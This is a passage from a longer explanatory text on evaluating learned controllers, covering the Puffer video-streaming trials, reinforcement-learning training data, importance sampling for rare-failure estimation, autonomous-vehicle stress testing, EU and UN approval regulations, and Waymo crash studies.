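Pensieve, which Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh published in 2017, is a neural network that picks the version directly. They trained it with reinforcement learning in a simulator that replayed recorded network speeds. Its reward depends on bitrate (the amount of data per second of video) rather than on SSIM.

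Fugu, which Yan and colleagues designed, combines model predictive control with a learned predictor:

1. A neural network receives the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks, current statistics about the connection, and the size of a proposed chunk.
2. It outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time.
3. The planner finds the versions of the next five chunks that give the highest expected score.

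The predictor takes chunk size as one of its inputs, so it can learn that small chunks download at lower speeds, an effect that ordinary replay leaves out. It can also learn from any recorded download, no matter which controller chose the chunk. Yan and colleagues retrained it every day on the previous 14 days of Puffer traffic.

The trial also included MPC-HM, a planner that predicts network speed from the harmonic mean of the last five measurements, and RobustMPC-HM, a more cautious version of it.

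In its original evaluation, Pensieve beat BBA and both of these planners, with reported gains of 12 to 25%. Most of that evaluation used an emulator, which runs real streaming software over a connection slowed down to match a recording. Pensieve also won in small tests on slow and fast real networks. Most of the evaluation used a single test video, but Puffer needed a version of Pensieve that could handle many.

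### The trial on Puffer

Puffer randomly assigned a controller to each visit, and viewers weren't told which one they had. Changing channel started a new stream but kept the same controller. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) first reported the results in a preprint, also called *Learning in situ*, which covered 458,801 eligible streams and 8.5 years of video. The published version covers 637,189 streams and 13.1 years.

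| Controller | Time stalled, preprint | Time stalled, published | Quality, preprint | Quality, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.12% | 0.13% | 16.9 dB | 16.64 dB |
| MPC-HM | 0.25% | 0.22% | 16.8 dB | 16.61 dB |
| BBA | 0.19% | 0.19% | 16.8 dB | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 0.17% | 16.5 dB | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.10% | 0.12% | 16.2 dB | 16.01 dB |

BBA, the simple rule, stalled for about 6.8 seconds per hour of viewing and Pensieve for 6.1, a difference well within the margin of error. BBA's picture quality was 0.3 dB higher, which was more than chance would explain.

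Pensieve had a disadvantage here, because the other four controllers were given the SSIM of every upcoming version and used it to choose between them. As with the heating controllers, part of the gap may come from the goal, since Pensieve was designed to increase bitrate rather than SSIM. But BBA also delivered a higher average bitrate than Pensieve.

Fugu was the only controller that consistently beat BBA on both stalls and quality. Its viewers stayed 5 to 9% longer than those of the other controllers. This is weak evidence that people noticed the difference, because the whole effect came from sessions of more than three hours and the preprint's estimate was 10 to 20%. Yan and colleagues say they don't fully understand the effect.

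More than half of the streams were excluded from the analysis, nearly all because the viewer watched for less than four seconds, often while flicking through channels. Excluding data after random assignment can bias a trial if one controller causes more viewers to leave. Yan and colleagues' flow chart is reassuring on this point, since the share excluded was 56 or 57% for every controller.

### Where the stalls were

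In the preprint, connections slower than 6 megabits per second made up 16% of viewing time and 82% of stalls. An hour on a slow connection therefore contained about 24 times as much stalling as an hour on a faster one. In the published version, the figures are 14% and 83%, which give a ratio of about 30.

Yan and colleagues reported in the preprint that Pensieve reduced stalls on slow connections but made picture quality considerably worse. The published text omits this remark, so the remark is weaker evidence than the overall results. If it is right, a tester who used only slow connections and counted only stalls would have preferred Pensieve to BBA. A change of weights can produce this kind of reversal.

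### From the emulator to real viewers

To find out why their results differed from earlier ones, Yan and colleagues built an emulator like the one in Pensieve's evaluation. It replayed more than 15 hours of broadband speeds recorded by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, and added a fixed delay of 40 milliseconds. In this emulator, Pensieve stalled least and MPC-HM had the best picture quality. On Puffer, however, both Fugu and RobustMPC-HM stalled less than Pensieve.

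Yan and colleagues also trained a second copy of Fugu entirely in the emulator and used it to stream video to real viewers in early 2019. It did worse than every other controller in the trial, and they call its performance "horrible". The copy trained on Puffer's traffic had the same design and did best, so the difference came from the training data.

This experiment can't separate the effects of unrepresentative recordings from those of an inaccurate emulator. The FCC speeds were distributed very differently from Puffer's, which is a condition error. The emulator also left out competing traffic and changes in delay, which is a model error.

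Yan and colleagues also retrained Pensieve on speeds sampled from real Puffer sessions, changing only the recordings, and ran it for a month in 2020 in a comparison covering 244,028 streams. It did better than the original Pensieve but still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. Training on recordings from the service where it was tested was therefore not enough to make Pensieve competitive. The remaining gap could come from the replay, from Pensieve's goal or from the difficulty of learning decisions by trial and error.

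Live data alone were not enough either. When Fugu's predictor gave a single download time instead of probabilities, time spent stalled rose by a factor of five. When a linear formula replaced the neural network, it rose by a factor of 2.5.

Yan and colleagues compared the daily-retrained Fugu with versions frozen in February, March, April and May 2019. Surprisingly, the old versions performed no worse, even up to 11 months after training. For testers, this suggests that using recordings from the service where the controller will run matters more than using recent ones, although an old controller could still perform badly after a sudden change in the network.

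A controller that learns by experimenting on live traffic can harm users. *Mowgli* (Agarwal, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measured this for video calls on a test system. While a reinforcement learning controller was training, 62% of calls had a lower bitrate than under the standard rule-based controller, and 43% froze more. Mowgli avoids these experiments by learning only from the standard controller's logs, without a simulator. Those logs contain many good decisions made too late, such as cutting the bitrate three seconds after the network slowed. Across emulated and real networks, Mowgli raised the average bitrate by 15 to 39% and cut freezing by 60 to 100%.

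### How much data a real comparison needs

Stalls are rare, so even a large trial measures them imprecisely. Only 3% of the streams in the preprint had any stall. With 1.75 years of video per controller, the 95% interval around each controller's stalling time was still ±10% to ±17%.

The published version has at least 2.5 years of data per controller. Its intervals, of 13 to 21%, are wider than the preprint's, although more data should have narrowed them. One possible reason is that a new team member corrected bugs in the analysis tools between the two versions, so the preprint's intervals may have been too narrow.

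Yan and colleagues calculate that about two years of video can reliably distinguish two controllers whose true performance differs by 15%. Since random error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, a difference of d per cent needs roughly

2 · (15/d)² years of video.

Confirming a 10% difference between two controllers takes 4.5 years of video, a 5% difference takes 18 years and a 1% difference takes 450. Puffer had about 60 viewers at a time, so it would need nearly four months to collect 18 years of video, even if all of its traffic went to the two controllers. The gains of 10 to 25% that earlier papers claimed are too small to confirm on real networks in a few hours or days.

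An emulator avoids most of this noise by giving every controller the same recorded network conditions. It can measure a 2% difference precisely, but that difference may not exist outside the emulator. Running more recordings from the same source narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct any mismatch between emulated and real conditions.

### A week at Facebook

Facebook had enough traffic to look for much smaller effects. In *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a controller in a simulator that replayed more than 100,000 traces from Facebook viewers. They then compared it with the company's existing rule-based controller for a week, in more than 30 million sessions.

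| Sessions | Change in bitrate | Change in stalls |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.6% | −0.4% |
| Poor connections | +5.9% | −2.4% |

Yan and colleagues describe the overall change in stalls as within statistical noise. The pattern is still plausible, because the choice of video version matters most when the network can't carry the best one. Averaging over all viewers dilutes any gain on these slower networks, since almost any controller would do well in many of the other sessions.

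Mao and colleagues did not deploy the neural network itself to viewers. Its choices varied almost linearly with network speed and stored video, so they replaced it with a linear formula that engineers could check. This replacement increased stalls by 0.8%, twice the overall reduction measured in the live test. The live result therefore shows that training on replayed traces could produce a slightly better rule for Facebook, but it probably understates what the neural network had learned.

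Rewards during training also varied widely between traces, because a viewer with a fast connection produces a high reward whatever the controller does. Mao and colleagues replayed each trace several times and compared each run with the average for that trace, so that the learner was rewarded for its choices rather than for easy network conditions. A tester can compare controllers in the same way, provided the replay is valid.

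### Synthetic and recorded training conditions

Recordings can cover too narrow a range of network conditions for training. Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *GENET*, trained congestion controllers on recordings from mobile networks and tested them on recordings from wired ones, and vice versa. In both cases, the learned controller did worse than BBR, a standard hand-designed controller. Controllers trained on synthetic networks also did worse than BBR when tested on recordings. Widening the range of synthetic conditions didn't solve the problem, because the learned controllers' lead over fixed rules shrank as the range grew, even when tested on conditions from that same range.

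Genet is a training method that looks for conditions where the learner is behind. For a set of conditions p, such as a range of speeds and how often the speed changes, it computes

gap(p) = score of a rule-based controller − score of the learner.

A large gap means that a better result is possible, as with the reference controller in AdvNet. Genet alternates training with a search for the conditions with the largest gap, and uses each new set of conditions for 30% of the training runs that follow. It can also add recordings whose speeds match the conditions it has selected.

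When the training data included recordings, Genet's video and congestion controllers scored 17 to 18% higher on new recordings than controllers trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This held for every mix of synthetic and recorded training data that Xia and colleagues gave the ordinary method, including recordings alone. Genet also beat ordinary training on recordings when it trained only on synthetic conditions, so in these tests how the training conditions were chosen mattered more than whether they were real.

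Video training used only 85 recordings from the FCC and 115 from Norwegian mobile networks, so the result may not hold for a service with tens of thousands of its own. Xia and colleagues also ran the controllers on five real internet paths, at least five times each, and Genet beat the other controllers in all but two cases. On one path, the network was always fast enough for the best video, which left nothing to improve. On another, Genet's congestion controller did worse because the network could queue more data than any network in its training. Five paths are too few to estimate how often such failures would occur.

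### Oversampling rare traces

Slow connections cause most stalls but are a small part of the recorded traces. In *PLUME*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that fewer than 6.5% of the Puffer traces from April and May 2021 had an average speed below the bitrate of the highest-quality version of the video. A controller trained on randomly drawn traces therefore spends nearly all its training time on connections where choosing a version is easy.

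Plume changes how often training uses each kind of trace. It computes statistics for every trace, keeps the most informative ones and uses them to sort the traces into groups. In the simpler of its two versions, each trace gets the weight

W = 1 / (its group's share of the traces),

which makes every group equally common in training. With two groups holding 6.5% and 93.5% of the traces, each slow trace would appear about 14 times as often as each fast one. The other version adjusts the weights during training, giving more to groups where the learner scores badly or its results are hard to predict.

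Patel and colleagues used the simpler version to train a new video controller, Gelato, in a simulator that replayed 40,000 Puffer traces. They then tested Gelato on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023, in a comparison covering 58.9 years of video.

| Compared with | Gelato's stalling time | Gelato's picture quality |
|---|---|---|
| BBA | 81% less | +0.15 dB |
| Fugu, February version | 78% less | +0.12 dB |
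| BOLA, retuned with CausalSim | 75% less | +0.28 dB |

According to Patel and colleagues, Gelato was the first controller on Puffer to make statistically significant improvements in both measures. The Fugu in this table was a frozen version, but Gelato had a similar advantage over the original Fugu in a separate 2022 comparison. Fugu's lead over BBA had shrunk. The published percentages imply that it stalled about 14% less than BBA during this year, compared with 32% less in 2019.

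Gelato changes the lesson of the 2019 trial because it succeeded with reinforcement learning on replayed traces, the approach that had failed for Pensieve. Rebalancing the traces explains only part of this success. A second Gelato, trained on randomly drawn traces, had almost the same picture quality and, by the published percentages, stalled about 58% less than BBA. Rebalancing removed 55% of the remaining stalling. Unlike the retrained Pensieve, Gelato had a training goal that included SSIM, received the size and quality of the next five chunks as input, and used a different network design. Any of these differences could have made the traces more useful.

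Patel and colleagues trained four networks with each method but put only the best one from each on Puffer, so the 55% figure is better evidence about those two controllers than about the two training methods. Rebalancing also helped in simulation, where they averaged over all four networks, which makes it less likely that the live result was due to one unusually good network.

Rebalancing applied only to training. The live test kept Puffer's natural mix of viewers, so its averages still describe what those viewers experienced.

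Gelato's training and test data came from different years of the same service, which sends video from one university server to viewers across the US. Yan and colleagues said they did not know whether Fugu would work from another location, and the same uncertainty applies to Gelato. A company with servers close to its viewers would need its own recordings and randomised trial.

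## Estimating real-world failure rates from extreme cases

Puffer could measure stalls directly because they happen every day. Fatal car crashes are so rare that a test fleet can drive for years without one, whether or not its cars are safer than human drivers. Testers therefore concentrate on dangerous conditions, but the failure rate they observe there is much higher than the rate in ordinary use. To estimate the ordinary rate from the observed one, they need to know how often the dangerous conditions occur.

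### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety by driving alone. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the earlier formula for tests without failures, the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109), or about 275 million miles.

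A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. This is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

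Testing the rate of less severe events takes less driving. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet's injury rate is below that of human drivers.

The calculation uses only the miles driven as evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would develop a car without taking precautions, so safe driving adds to confidence that already exists. The post acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove even with that earlier confidence. A simulator can cover the miles faster, but one that reproduces ordinary traffic spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving.

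### Weighting each result by its real frequency

Importance sampling generalises the earlier correction for testing severe weeks more often than they occur. Let P(x) be the frequency of condition x in real use and q(x) its frequency in the test. Each result gets the weight

P(x) / q(x),

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed episodes, divided by the number of all episodes.

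In this invented example, a tester runs 500 extreme episodes and 500 ordinary ones.

| | Extreme | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| Failure rate in the test | 10% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Weight, if extremes are 1% of real use | 0.02 | 1.98 | |
| Contribution to the estimated rate | 0.10% | 0.20% | **0.30%** |
| Weight, if extremes are 3% of real use | 0.06 | 1.94 | |
| Contribution to the estimated rate | 0.30% | 0.19% | **0.49%** |

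The raw failure rate of 5.1% applies only to the mix of episodes the tester chose. If extremes make up 1% of real use, the estimated failure rate is 0.30%. Two thirds of that comes from ordinary conditions, where the controller failed once in 500 runs. One more ordinary failure would have raised the estimate to 0.50%, about as much as tripling the frequency of extremes would. The 95% interval for the ordinary failure rate is 0.005% to 1.1%.

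### Where to run the next thousand episodes

For the most precise overall estimate, the number of episodes in each group should be proportional to

(share of real use) × √[p(1 − p)],

where p is the group's failure rate. If extremes are 1% of use, this gives 0.003 for the extreme group and 0.044 for the ordinary one, so about 94% of episodes should be ordinary. If extremes are 3% of use, the figure is 83%.

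The standard error of the 0.30% estimate is 0.198 percentage points. Another thousand extreme episodes would leave it at 0.198, while another thousand ordinary ones would reduce it to about 0.115. Oversampling extremes made this estimate slightly less precise than drawing the original thousand episodes at random from real use, which would have had an expected standard error of 0.172.

Oversampling extreme cases helps when nearly all failures happen in them. If the tester knew that the failure rate in ordinary cases was zero, they could estimate the overall rate from 500 extreme episodes with a standard error of 0.013 percentage points. Random sampling from real use would take about 55,000 episodes to match that precision.

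The recommended split depends on the ordinary failure rate, which the tester can barely estimate from one failure, so it is sensible to run a few thousand more ordinary episodes and then recalculate. The tester should also examine that one failure. If it involved low sun, for example, low sun could become a separate group with its own frequency. A developer who wants to find faults to fix, rather than estimate the failure rate, may still prefer the extreme episodes, which produce 50 times as many failures per run.

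### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that makes a system fail. Researchers first developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance software. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a simulated car approaching pedestrians at a crossing. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensor readings.

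A sequence that ends in a crash gets a score based on its probability, which amounts to

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T),

where p(x_t) is the probability of the event at step t. A sequence that ends without a crash gets a large penalty, which grows with the distance between the car and the pedestrian. The penalty guides the search towards crashes, and the probabilities then guide it towards plausible ones. Suppose a pedestrian's sudden sprint has a probability of 1 in 10,000, while three small events in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, also cause a crash. The three small events have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, so the search prefers them.

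Searching for the most likely failure is more informative than AdvNet's search for the most damaging network pattern, because it takes probability into account, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Suppose one car can crash in only one way, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per attempt, and another can crash in 50 separate ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The second car crashes more often, once in 200 attempts. But its most likely crash is less probable than the first car's, so a tester who compared only those two probabilities would choose the second car.

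### Estimating crash rates from learned adversarial traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combines a search for dangerous traffic with importance sampling. The method starts with a simulation of ordinary traffic, based on recorded driving, in which each surrounding vehicle has a probability for every possible manoeuvre, such as changing lane or braking at a certain rate. In the accelerated test, a neural network raises the probability that one selected vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre at a critical moment. All the other vehicles drive normally.

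The weight of an episode is the product, over all its steps, of

(probability of the manoeuvre in ordinary traffic) / (probability in the test).

Suppose a driver would cut in at a given moment once in 10,000 times, and the test makes this happen once in 10. A crash that follows the cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the driver doesn't cut in, the episode gets a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or 1.11, because the test makes normal driving at that moment slightly too rare.

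The network is hard to train because most simulated driving contains no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore removed every step where no crash was near and trained on the rest. In a two-lane highway test with 400-metre episodes, this removed 99.8% of the steps. The reward favoured traffic that made the final estimate less variable, rather than simply traffic that caused more crashes.

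They checked the results against ordinary simulation of the same highway.

| | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes run for the check | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Raw crashes per million episodes | 0.158 | 3,210 |
| Crashes implied by these figures | about 37 | about 10,100 |
| Episodes needed for a margin of ±30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

After weighting, the adversarial test gave the same crash rates as ordinary simulation, both overall and by type of crash, within the precision of the comparison. It needed about 2,100 times fewer episodes to reach a given precision. But ordinary simulation produced only 37 crashes, so its crash rate has a 90% margin of about ±27%. The agreement makes a large error in the weighted rates unlikely, but an error of 10 or 20% could have gone unnoticed, especially in the rate for a single type of crash.

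Across seven highway set-ups, the reported speed-up ranged from about 940 to 2,300 times. It was smallest for 25-kilometre trips, on which crashes are less rare. These ratios compare numbers of test episodes and exclude the computing needed to train the traffic. Feng and colleagues reused the same traffic for a second driving controller without retraining and still needed about a thousand times fewer episodes.

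They also tested a real car on two tracks, where it responded to simulated vehicles that software added to its surroundings. The crash estimates reached the ±30% margin after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. With ordinary traffic, this would have taken an estimated 25 million and 21 million runs, more than 100,000 times as many. Nobody can run that many track tests, so these estimates could not be checked the way the simulation estimates were.

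When the network instead learned only from the traffic it was currently generating, crashes became more frequent during training, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if the test can produce every crash that ordinary traffic can. If the test produces some type of crash extremely rarely, most tests will contain none of that type, and the estimate will usually be too low with no visible sign of a problem.

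### When the weights are wrong or missing

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal those from simulated ordinary traffic, so any errors in the traffic model carry over into the estimates. If a crash needs three unusual manoeuvres and the model gives each one half its true probability, that crash will get an eighth of the weight it should. Their model covers other vehicles and the shape of the road but leaves out factors such as weather.

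In the thermostat and driving records described earlier, rare events appear a few times or not at all, so their frequencies are poorly known. The tester can show how much this uncertainty affects the estimated failure rate by repeating the calculation over a plausible range of frequencies. In the example with 51 failures, each additional percentage point of extremes adds about 0.1 percentage points to the estimate. If nearly all failures came from extremes, doubling the frequency of extremes would nearly double the estimate.

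The simulator is also likely to be least accurate in extreme cases, because its designers have the fewest measurements there. In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, only five of eight runs that recreated simulated hazards were unsafe. If the same proportion applied to the 50 extreme failures in the example, the estimate would fall from 0.30% to 0.26%. Failures that the simulator misses could change the estimate more. If one in a thousand ordinary episodes that passed in simulation would fail on the road, the estimate would rise to 0.40%. A paired check that repeats only the simulated failures would not find these missed failures.

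An invented condition with no known frequency can't be weighted in an estimate of the failure rate. The five extreme climates that Jang and colleagues designed can reveal weaknesses in a thermostat, but its scores there can't be converted into a yearly failure rate. Sometimes the tester can set an upper limit on how much a condition adds to the failure rate. A condition that occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes adds at most 0.01 percentage points, even if the controller always fails in it, though a hundred such conditions could together add up to one percentage point.

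Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight openly available driving systems and found that, for most of them, passing an extreme test did not guarantee passing easier ones. Testers therefore need to include ordinary episodes even when a controller does well in extreme ones. Li and colleagues also warn that many extreme tests create situations the car could not physically survive, which leads testers to reject safe systems.

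### What the EU requires

Regulators deal with these weaknesses by asking for several kinds of evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the driving system of a fully automated vehicle in the EU. It combines:

- **Scenarios:** ordinary traffic, critical situations and equipment failures, derived from both data and expert knowledge.
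- **An audit:** a review of the manufacturer's safety design and of how it manages safety.
- **Physical tests:** track and road tests that the approval authority carries out or witnesses.
- **Simulation:** allowed as evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. Approval may not rest on simulation alone.
- **In-service reporting:** data from vehicles on the road after approval.

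Tests of critical scenarios should include values beyond those already in databases. The regulation therefore calls for handcrafted cases as well as recorded ones, and the manufacturer must supply evidence for the assumptions behind them.

It also limits how extreme some cases can be. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

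v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the difference in speed, β is the car's strongest braking, ρ is its reaction time and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. With the regulation's values for an ordinary car (6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds), the limit is 1.64 seconds at a speed difference of 60 km/h. For a vehicle with standing passengers, which has to brake more gently, it is 3.63 seconds. Below the limit, the regulation no longer assumes that the car can avoid the crash. This is a version of the rule that some controller must be able to succeed.

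The regulation suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation, although manufacturers may justify another measure. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred vehicles running continuously. A manufacturer can't do this before approval, so it has to rely on other evidence.

To show that a simulator is credible, the manufacturer must:

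1. Keep each version of the software used for approval and make every result traceable to its version and settings.
2. Document the data used to adjust and check the models, and show that they cover the functions being simulated.
3. List the scenarios used for checking, with the limits of their settings.
4. Explain the assumptions and sources of uncertainty, and measure how much random models vary.
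5. Justify why the remaining difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for the purpose of the test.
6. Check the code and calculations for errors, and test how sensitive the results are to changes in the inputs.

The outcome should define the range of conditions in which the simulator can support approval. The fifth requirement leaves it to the manufacturer to propose how large a difference is acceptable, so much depends on how critically the authority reviews that proposal. Under another provision, the checks should be sufficient for the simulator to work equally well in scenarios they don't cover. The earlier robot experiments with unfamiliar objects suggest that this is hard to guarantee.

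*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated parking in March 2026. Until then, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each fully automated type per year. The new rules prepare for lifting this limit, starting with parking systems. These systems may drive at up to 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. Unlike the rule for cars that cut in, this requirement sets no time threshold below which a crash counts as unavoidable, so an authority could design a test that no vehicle can pass.

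### The UN regulation

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted common safety rules for automated driving (UN News, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, its companion, also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

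The two texts specify fewer tests with fixed pass marks than the EU regulation does. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after approval, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. For the companion text, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that this evidence must include virtual, track and real-world tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must demonstrate the credibility of all three kinds of test.

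Officials are still working out how to apply these rules. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no assessment method, and assessment methods that correspond to no requirement. Participants in a separate UN workshop discussed using the regulation's approach to virtual testing for other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the workshop left open how to define levels of credibility and how large the safety margins for simulator errors should be.

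Monitoring after approval could use near-crashes, which are more common than crashes. The European Commission tested two warning measures on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, as GlobalAutoRegs also records. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the better measure, which used the distance to the vehicle in front, would identify the crash about 88% of the time. The measure is useful for finding dangerous moments in a large fleet's data, but the result does not show that a fleet with fewer near-crashes will have proportionally fewer deaths.

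### Waymo's reconstructed crashes and its road record

Waymo has published both simulated tests on real crashes and crash statistics from its driverless cars. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then simulated what would have happened if Waymo's software had replaced one of the human drivers.

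| Driver replaced by the software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the crash | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

The first row is the weaker evidence of skill, because many of these crashes began with a driver speeding or running a red light. A car that obeys traffic laws avoids starting such a crash without having to handle an emergency. The second row shows how the software responds to someone else's mistake. In the crashes that remained unchanged, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

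Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) later compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (95% interval: 39 to 99%) and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

Both results favour Waymo, but they do not show that the reconstructions predicted the road record. A fleet's crash rate is

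The software's crash rate equals the human crash rate multiplied by the share of human crashes that the software would still have, plus the rate of crashes that the software would have but humans would not.

The reconstructions help estimate only the share in the first term. Every case began as a human crash, so the test could not measure how often the software would cause a crash where a human would have driven safely.

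The reconstructions covered fatal crashes in one Arizona suburb, while the road comparison covered mostly non-fatal crashes in several cities, after years of changes to the software. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have averaged about 0.6 deaths over the road comparison's 56.7 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have had a 54% chance of no deaths, so the distance was too short to check a prediction about fatal crashes.

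For a stronger test of prediction, Waymo could use simulation to estimate a rate for each type of crash, weighted by how often the situations leading to it occur and including crashes that only the software would cause. It could publish those rates before releasing new software or entering a new city, then compare them with the crashes that follow. Injury crashes at junctions would be a good place to start because they are common enough to count within a few years.
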